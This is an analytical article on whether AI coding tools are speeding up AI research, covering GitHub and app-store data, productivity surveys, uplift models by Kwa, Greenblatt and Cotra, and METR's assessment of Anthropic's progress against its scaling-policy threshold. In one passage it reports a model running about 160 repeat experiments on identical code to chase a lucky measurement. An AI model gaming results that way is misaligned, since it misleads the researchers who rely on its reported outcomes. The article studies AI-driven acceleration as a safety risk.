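Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete and both kinds of agent, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| What a programmer produces | Multiple of earlier output |
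|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a packaged version of a program for people to use. The study's main figures are a 180% increase in commits and a 30% increase in releases, which appear in the table as 2.8 and 1.3.

The proposed explanation is that each stage needs human effort as well as the output of the previous stage. Someone has to decide whether the code does the right thing, fit it together with other changes and judge when the product is ready. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people put the same effort into the next, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

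[θAᵖ + (1 − θ)]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output depends on the stage before it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human effort. When σ is below 1, more code is a poor substitute for that effort. The autocomplete results fit best when θ is 0.75 and σ is 0.25, which makes p equal to −3.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From this, the formula gives a factor of 1.54 for files and, using each result as the next A, 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The measured factors, in the same order, were 1.51, 1.36, 1.11, 1.14 and 1.10. If autocomplete could produce unlimited code, Aᵖ would be zero at the first step, and files would still grow by a factor of only 1.59. Releases would grow by the same factor as before to two decimal places,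 1.09, so in this model writing code faster adds almost nothing to releases once the later stages are the bottleneck.

The model assumes that people don't shift their effort to the later stages when coding gets easier, although in practice they would. Agents also help with the later stages. When Demirer and colleagues applied the model fitted to autocomplete data to supervised agents, it predicted smaller gains in files, commits and pull requests than the agents achieved. The gain therefore shrinks because of what today's tools can do, and it could shrink less as agents take over more review and testing.

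The size of the gains is also uncertain, since programmers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as they get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI. Its adopters were still making 23% more commits months later, so timing may explain part of the AI effect, though supervised agents raised commits by much more, 109%. The combined figures add results from people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to results from people who adopted agents in 2025. The release figure doesn't include any gain from unsupervised agents, because they can't publish releases themselves, and it leaves out work that takes longer than 30 weeks to ship.

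App store data show the gains from coding agents shrinking further between release and use. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat from 2024 to 2025. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

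The two large observational studies disagree about why the gains grow over time. Demirer et al. found that, among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the effect rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Autocomplete users, whose underlying model didn't change during the study, showed no such rise. He et al. found that output grew as developers used the tools more, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after any new model. But so few developers still worked without AI by then (36 after Opus 4.6) that this comparison could easily have missed an effect. Better models are the more likely cause of the late-2025 rise. If so, the gains can keep growing as models improve, whereas gains from practice would level off once programmers had learned to use the tools.

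### Time saved and value added

AI can save a lot of time on work that hardly matters. METR had a language model estimate how long the work in its staff's Claude Code sessions would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, then divided this by the time each person spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13, and METR treats them as a loose upper limit on the real gain in productivity. One staff member checked eight pull requests and found that they wouldn't have done three and a half of them without AI.

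The ratio also leaves out the rest of the working day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers, and asked about speed and value separately. The median answer was that AI made people three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Even the lower figure could be too high, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and the programmers in that trial had thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down.

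Epoch AI applied the language-model method to 41 core contributors to the public repository for OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, they produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure represents only two of 101 working days, and the share was 0.7% of 422 days in the third quarter of 2025. The rise looks real, but its size is uncertain because it depends on estimates by AI judges, the highest of which was typically 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also warns that engineers without AI would have built less or built something different, so this too is only an upper limit on the time saved.

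### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines, so it doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did or how much human work it replaced. If total output has grown eightfold, as Anthropic also reports, the remaining 20% could be 1.6 times as much code as engineers used to merge.

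The eightfold increase is in the lines of code a typical engineer merged per day, from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, though the article's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says the number almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The overstatement could be large, since in the GitHub data a 17-fold increase in lines came with only 1.3 times as many releases. But Anthropic's engineers mostly build tools and run experiments rather than publish apps, so that ratio can't simply be applied to them. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without AI. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower.

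Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing its checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. The results show rapid improvement at one kind of research engineering, but they don't measure how much faster Anthropic can train its own models. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, and the model doesn't have to choose the goal or how to measure it.

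In a test closer to research itself, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

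Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because the researcher had chosen badly in these cases, an ordinary suggestion could be enough to win. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

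## How faster coding translates into faster AI progress

Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code as they did in 2024, but its models aren't improving eight times as fast. Extra code first has to make researchers more productive. Those researchers then have to find better algorithms, and algorithms are only one source of better models. The gain usually shrinks at each step, because something that AI hasn't sped up starts to hold back the rest. One set of estimates for mid-2026 looks like this:

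| Quantity | Multiple of its level without AI | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Code output | 8 | |
| Researcher uplift | 2.8 | Researchers also plan, discuss and interpret results |
| Rate of algorithmic improvement | 1.8 | Testing ideas takes compute |
| Overall speed-up | 1.5 | Part of progress comes from bigger training runs |

The 2.8 comes from a model by Thomas Kwa of METR, and the last two figures apply a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

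### From code to researcher uplift

A researcher uplift of 3 means that AI helps as much as if everyone did everything three times as fast, including thinking and meetings. In July 2026 Kwa estimated the uplift at Anthropic with a production function, a formula economists use to relate the inputs of work to its output. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1 − β).

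Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor M and everything else stays the same, the uplift is

U = M^β.

Kwa set β at one half, roughly the median answer among the people he asked. Eight times the code then gives an uplift of √8, or 2.83. The uplift depends heavily on the time share. If researchers had spent a third of their time coding, it would be 2, and at 60% it would be 3.5.

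The formula also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise to 3.2.

### Why the elasticity of substitution barely matters

The Cobb-Douglas function fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1, far above the 0.25 that best fits Demirer and colleagues' autocomplete data. Kwa also tried a more general formula in which σ can vary:

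research output = [β(code)^ρ + (1 − β)(everything else)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

This has the same form as Demirer and colleagues' formula, but Kwa lets researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. For each σ, he worked out how much faster AI must make an hour of coding to produce eight times the code:

| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
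|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. When code easily replaces other work, extra code is worth more, which raises the estimate. But researchers then spend more of the day coding, so less of the eightfold increase comes from AI making each hour more productive, which lowers the estimate. Near σ = 1, the first effect is proportional to (ln M)²/2 and the second to ln M. These two quantities are equal at M = e², or about 7.4, and at M = 8 they are 2.16 and 2.08.

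Anthropic's figure falls so close to e² partly by luck. But even with four times the code, the estimate would only range from 1.87 to 2.14 as σ goes from 0.5 to 2.

The result depends much more on researchers dividing their time well. If they kept spending half their time on code out of habit, eight times the code would give an uplift of 1.78 at σ = 0.5, and only 1.26 at σ = 0.25, Demirer and colleagues' value.

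Kwa considers such low elasticities implausible. At σ = 0.3, AI would have to make coding 114 times as fast, and researchers would spend almost no time on it. With no substitution at all, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because researchers could at most double their other work by giving it all their time. But someone who trusts the low elasticity could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff write more code than is useful. Kwa suggests measuring how their time has shifted, but this would only partly resolve the disagreement, since an unchanged share of time spent coding could mean either that σ is close to 1 or that habits haven't changed.

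### What could bring the uplift below two

The calculation treats each new line of code as equal to an old one, but AI tends to write longer code for the same job. In METR's first productivity trial, ten of the programmers added 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 to correct for this gives 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of 2.1.

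Kwa doubts that wordy code inflates the figure by more than about a factor of two. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that increase, and the later models don't seem much wordier. This argument is reasonable, but researchers who no longer have time to read the code may also stop noticing when it gets longer.

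People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include making a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If people choose sensibly, such work has some value, since a job that AI cuts from 25 hours to one must be worth at least an hour of their time. But people may also do it because coding with AI is fun.

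AI probably speeds up low-stakes coding more than high-stakes coding, and Kwa modelled the two separately. In one version, researchers split their coding time equally between them before using AI. AI then makes the low-stakes work 23 times as fast and the high-stakes work 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift drops to 2.5. The uplift ranges from 2.66 to 2.33 as the low-stakes share varies from 30% to 90%. Also applying the correction for wordiness lowers it to between 1.84 and 2.08.

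Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2 and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing closer to 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. The eightfold figure also covers everyone who merges code at Anthropic, so research has sped up less if jobs outside research account for much of the growth. These corrections are moderate and probably all apply, so the code figure alone can't establish that the uplift exceeds 2.

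### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers have to test their ideas, and AI that writes code faster doesn't supply more chips to run the tests on. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt gives a rule of thumb for the combined effect:

algorithmic speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45.

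The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of improvement. If AI multiplies only the labour, the second factor is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then makes algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the rate requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

Kwa uses this 3.5 as the uplift that would double Anthropic's overall rate of progress. Greenblatt's own calculation has one more step. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to bigger training runs, which AI labour doesn't speed up:

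overall speed-up = 2/3 × algorithmic speed-up + 1/3.

If algorithms improve 1.77 times as fast, overall AI progress is 1.5 times as fast. For the overall rate to double, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3.

The exponents are Greenblatt's judgment. He finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, and the choice makes a large difference:

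| Exponent on labour | Uplift that doubles algorithmic progress | Uplift that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

The exponent should be low if laboratories already have more good ideas than they can test, and high if better-designed experiments can make up for a shortage of chips. Greenblatt trusts the rule only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

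Compute is also growing, but that growth doesn't count as a speed-up from AI. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by the same rule raises the research input 1.6-fold a year. Part of that growth only makes up for ideas becoming harder to find.

### Working backwards from a doubled rate

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the overall rate of progress, which METR found had roughly doubled at Anthropic, to how much faster the researchers must be working. She separates algorithms from training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall rate to double. The lower figure is right if algorithms supply two-thirds of all progress, as in Greenblatt's split, and the higher if they supply half, as Ho and colleagues estimated. Cotra widens the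 range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

She then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so each has an exponent of one half. Squaring to undo the square root gives an uplift of 4 to 9.

That uplift is enough only at the start. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, and each further one takes more work. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months at that pace, the uplift may need to be about 10, though she calls this very uncertain.

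Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to researchers living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is worth far more than turning each researcher into a team of ten, because the extra people would have to coordinate and couldn't all work on steps that must follow one another. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

Kwa and Cotra answer nearly the same question, Kwa with 3.5 and Cotra with 10. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time leads from one number to the other.

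| Assumption | Uplift needed to double the overall rate |
|---|---|
| All progress follows Greenblatt's rule (Kwa) | 2^(1/0.55) = 3.5 |
| Bigger training runs supply a third of progress | 2.5^(1/0.55) = 5.3 |
| Labour and experiment compute matter equally | 2.5² = 6.3 |
| Bigger training runs supply half of progress | 3² = 9 |
| Ideas have become harder to find during months of faster progress | about 10 |

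Changing the exponent from 0.55 to 0.5 makes little difference. Most of the gap arises because Kwa leaves out training compute.

The two estimates also start from different evidence. Kwa's code figure is for the second quarter of 2026, while METR's assessment runs to October and includes newer internal models. The doubling is also imprecise, since METR's interval for the speed-up is roughly 1.3 to 3, as reported by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A speed-up of 1.3 requires an uplift of only 2 under Greenblatt's constants, while a speed-up of 3 requires an uplift of 12. Kwa's central uplift estimate of 2.5 therefore doesn't conflict with METR's finding, but it fits best if the true speed-up is near the bottom of the interval or if the uplift rose quickly over the summer.

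Greenblatt's own forecast looks too low. In April 2026 he guessed that the uplift was about 1.55, which gives an overall speed-up of about 1.2 under his formula. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. Unless much of the speed-up had causes other than AI, researchers have gained more from AI than he thought.

### What staff surveys can show

The most direct way to estimate the uplift is to ask researchers. In an early Anthropic staff survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. By spring 2026, the typical answer was a fourfold gain. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic staff of about a twelvefold gain with internal models, which she notes is surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can mean very different things by a productivity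 multiplier.

The fourfold figure appeared in April 2026 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the company's tests of the model. Greenblatt complained that Anthropic published neither the question nor how long people had spent on it. He thought an uplift of 4 very unlikely, but distinguished it from the claim that people would need four times as long to do their current work without AI.

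Suppose an employee works 40 hours in a week using AI. They spend 30 hours on core work that would have taken 45 without AI, and 10 hours on extra tasks that would have taken 115. All of this would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the employee could honestly report a fourfold speedup. But if the extra tasks are worthless, the employee has done 45 hours' worth of useful work in 40 hours, a speedup of about 1.1 times.

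In its June article, Anthropic described the question as covering only projects that people would have worked on anyway. This should exclude some of the extra work, though people can also do low-value work within a worthwhile project.

Anthropic didn't treat the survey result as a measure of faster progress. In the system card, it estimated that the gain would have to be about ten times larger, or around fortyfold, for the overall rate of progress to double. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this because he estimates that an uplift of about fivefold is enough. For fortyfold to be right, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, which is below the lowest value he considers plausible. He suspects that the survey mostly captured people's general impressions, in which case multiplying its result by ten doesn't mean much.

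Anthropic had also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than first thought or different in kind. In some cases that looked like independent discovery, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic notes that it checked only the positive claims, so it could have missed unreported contributions. Other examples show that activity can increase without a matching increase in progress. After one optimisation job, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code in search of a lucky measurement.

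METR distrusts self-reports for reasons beyond the overestimates in its first trial. In its 2026 survey of technical workers, seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could review public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

Surveys can also understate what AI can do. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises a different survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as any chance below 50%. Anthropic told employees it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and later contacted the five whose answers implied greater capability. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these follow-ups, but it thinks the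 arrangement could have led employees to understate the model's abilities.

METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity about the value of work instead of its speed. Greenblatt would ask employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about them in detail. Either change would reduce the confusion, but the answers would still be opinions about working without AI, which fewer and fewer people at these companies remember well.

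METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a controlled comparison instead of relying on such opinions. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and everyone had eight working hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because nobody had to work without AI, the design avoids the refusals that spoiled METR's second productivity trial. But it measures the gain over an older model, not over having no AI, and it covers a single task with a result that is easy to measure.

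## Evidence from inside the laboratories

Surveys and timed tasks measure what AI does for its users. An outsider who wants to know whether a company's models are improving faster needs data on the models themselves, including those the company never releases. METR had such data for its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

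### What METR could see

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list, which also includes separate metrics for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model.

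METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR got more access than it had expected. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety.

The redactions are a bigger problem for readers. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that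 the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be right, but METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

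### The trend on Anthropic's index

METR measured progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models that Anthropic never released can be dated from the day most employees could start using them, which puts them on the same timeline as public models. METR then compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

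| Estimate | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The LessWrong user dprkay, in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), puts Anthropic's new trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9, the ratio of the new rate to the earlier one, gives an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

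The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. This range shows how much Lewis's objection about unequal units affects the estimate. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the index by itself is weak evidence for a doubling.

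Saturation makes this worse, because models increasingly score close to 100% on Anthropic's benchmarks. On the index's S-curve, an error of two percentage points in a score of 95% changes a model's estimated capability more than six times as much as the same error in a score of 50%. The capability of recent models is therefore the hardest to estimate, and the new slope depends on those estimates.

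METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the later rise is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so a comparison across companies understates its progress. The two explanations have opposite implications for the true rate, and the public data aren't enough to choose between them.

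Most of the METR team settled on a figure of about two after weighing the index and the redacted evidence. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, those with clear criteria for success. News reports tended to omit that condition. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", a broader claim than METR made.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

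METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but described this estimate as substantially uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also calls it tentative. METR was much more confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then AI made progress 1.67 times as fast, not twice as fast. With an old rate of 1 and a new rate of 2, progress without AI would have run at 1.2, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is 1.67. AI's multiple would be 1.3 if the total rate had risen only to 1.4, and about 2.1 if it had risen to 3. With Greenblatt's constants, a multiple of 1.67 requires a researcher uplift of about 3.5, compared with 5.3 for a multiple of 2. The calculation ignores any help AI gave before October 2025.

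The interviews offer some support for AI as the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try many more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Among the eleven people METR quoted, dprkay counts two who mentioned hiring and a third who favored a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. They reported a twelvefold gain from internal models, but that figure came from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and METR gave it very little weight.

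METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and AI became the main cause later. This is plausible because the models and the agents built on them improved a lot in the intervening year. But for AI's share to reach 80% without the total slowing down, the other factors must have faded at about the same time as AI's contribution grew. METR's reasons for believing this are redacted, so the 80% is the hardest of its main figures to check.

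For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Was Claude Mythos Preview a one-off jump?

A rival explanation appeared in spring 2026, before METR began its work. Anthropic had fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars.

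Leaked information indicated that Mythos belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Opus. If the extra 5.8 points came from size, they were a one-time jump, and later models should have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. Opus 4.7 seemed to confirm this, because it belonged to the older tier and was still on the old trend.

Evidence on Mythos Preview's size is limited. One speculative estimate put its training at about 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI's long-run compute trend predicts for a leading model. But a model can be on the industry's trend and still be far above its own company's trend. METR's finding about compute doesn't settle the question either. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview may have been on Anthropic's compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 fell well below it. The gap between the two tiers would then look like a jump even if total compute had grown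 steadily.

A single model wasn't enough to distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper slope. If the slope had changed from 13.6 to 29 points a year in October 2025, the best model six months later would have been 7.7 points above the old line. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which is close to 7.7 given that the uncertainty for one model is often several points. The predictions were much further apart by October 2026, when a jump alone would still leave the best model 5.8 points above the old line and the steeper slope would put it about 15 points above.

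Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change. He thinks the unreleased internal models rule this out. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

However, the data include fewer independent points than they seem to. Two of the unreleased models, labelled Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models. dprkay takes each to be a different version of its public counterpart, built on the same pretraining. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

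dprkay also had Claude redraw METR's graph under other assumptions. With a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a new slope, the new slope came out at 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay's preferred reading is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

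The delay also weakens the argument from Opus 4.7. Training a model takes months, and Opus 4.7 came out soon after Mythos Preview, so it could hardly have gained much from researchers using Mythos to build it. Later Opus models are a better test, and they caught up. dprkay found that models outside the Mythos tier have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos tier. At those rates, the gap of about five points between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would close in about eight months. Opus 5.5 is already near the Mythos trend.

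Better research methods would produce that convergence, but so would distillation, in which smaller models learn from Mythos's outputs. If distillation is the cause, the Opus models' faster improvement should last only until they catch up with the larger tier.

A jump alone no longer fits the scores. A jump combined with a slope that steepens by a factor of perhaps 1.6 or 1.7 fits about as well as METR's single bend, which steepens it by a factor of 1.9. The difference matters for forecasts because the jump won't repeat unless Anthropic makes another unusually large model.

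### Did the reasoning speed-up reach Anthropic late?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that now includes a response to METR, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist accepts that the slope changed but doubts the suggested cause. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that the industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate until late 2025, when that rate rose by a similar factor.

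On this account, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, about a year apart. If the whole industry had sped up twice, progress at the frontier would now be four times as fast as before 2024. Anthropic's speed-up may simply have come when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's earlier speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

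In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd shows that growth in the combined revenue of frontier companies also sped up because Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI, became a larger part of the total. Leaving out Gemini, combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. With any total, it is therefore sensible to look at companies separately.

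The late-arrival account also explains why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. OpenAI's fast progress after 2024 would already be in the baseline, so the measured increase would be smaller.

The weak point of this explanation is timing, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already write out long reasoning in February 2025, months before the break. The explanation therefore works only if a much larger increase in reinforcement learning came later. That could have happened without faster growth in total compute, if Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. METR could have checked this because it saw training compute for each domain separately, but the public can't.

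METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about what has kept the rate high since late 2025 than about late 2025 itself, when both think AI was not the main cause. Nostalgebraist attributes the later gains to multiplying a small reinforcement-learning budget. Such gains should shrink once the budget is large, and dprkay guesses that it now takes up so much of training compute that doubling its share again may be impossible. METR attributes the later gains to AI doing research, which has no such built-in limit. The trend was still steep in October 2026, which somewhat favours METR's explanation. But OpenAI's faster rate lasted well over a year, so one year at Anthropic isn't long enough to rule out nostalgebraist's.

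### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The cause matters to Anthropic's own rules as well. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits it to safety measures that depend on how capable its models are. The version in effect since July 2026 includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Cotra summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
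2. The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, and not to compute or other inputs.

METR's estimate comes close to the first condition but uses a different baseline. AI was already giving some help by 2025, so comparing with 2024 and 2025 could understate the gain over a period without that help. But METR warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would overstate the gain because the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate.

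The second condition can be read in two ways. METR's estimates satisfy it if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubled rate. If AI has to double the rate by itself, and it accounts for 80% of the acceleration, total progress would have to be 2.67 times as fast as before, which METR considers possible but not most likely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the revised threshold among the changes to the policy. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

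METR calculated from data in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, but the estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter in practice, and the public wording hid how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

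METR had been harsher about the previous report, from February. METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative. The report had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The July threshold covers that possibility because it depends on the rate of progress, not on whether a model can replace a researcher.

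In early November, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the filing required before a public share offering in the United States, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who took no part in METR's project and hadn't seen the redacted material, concluded from METR's public assessment that Anthropic had already met it. The first condition counts expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic could meet the threshold before its measured rate had doubled.

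### OpenAI's figures on its own research

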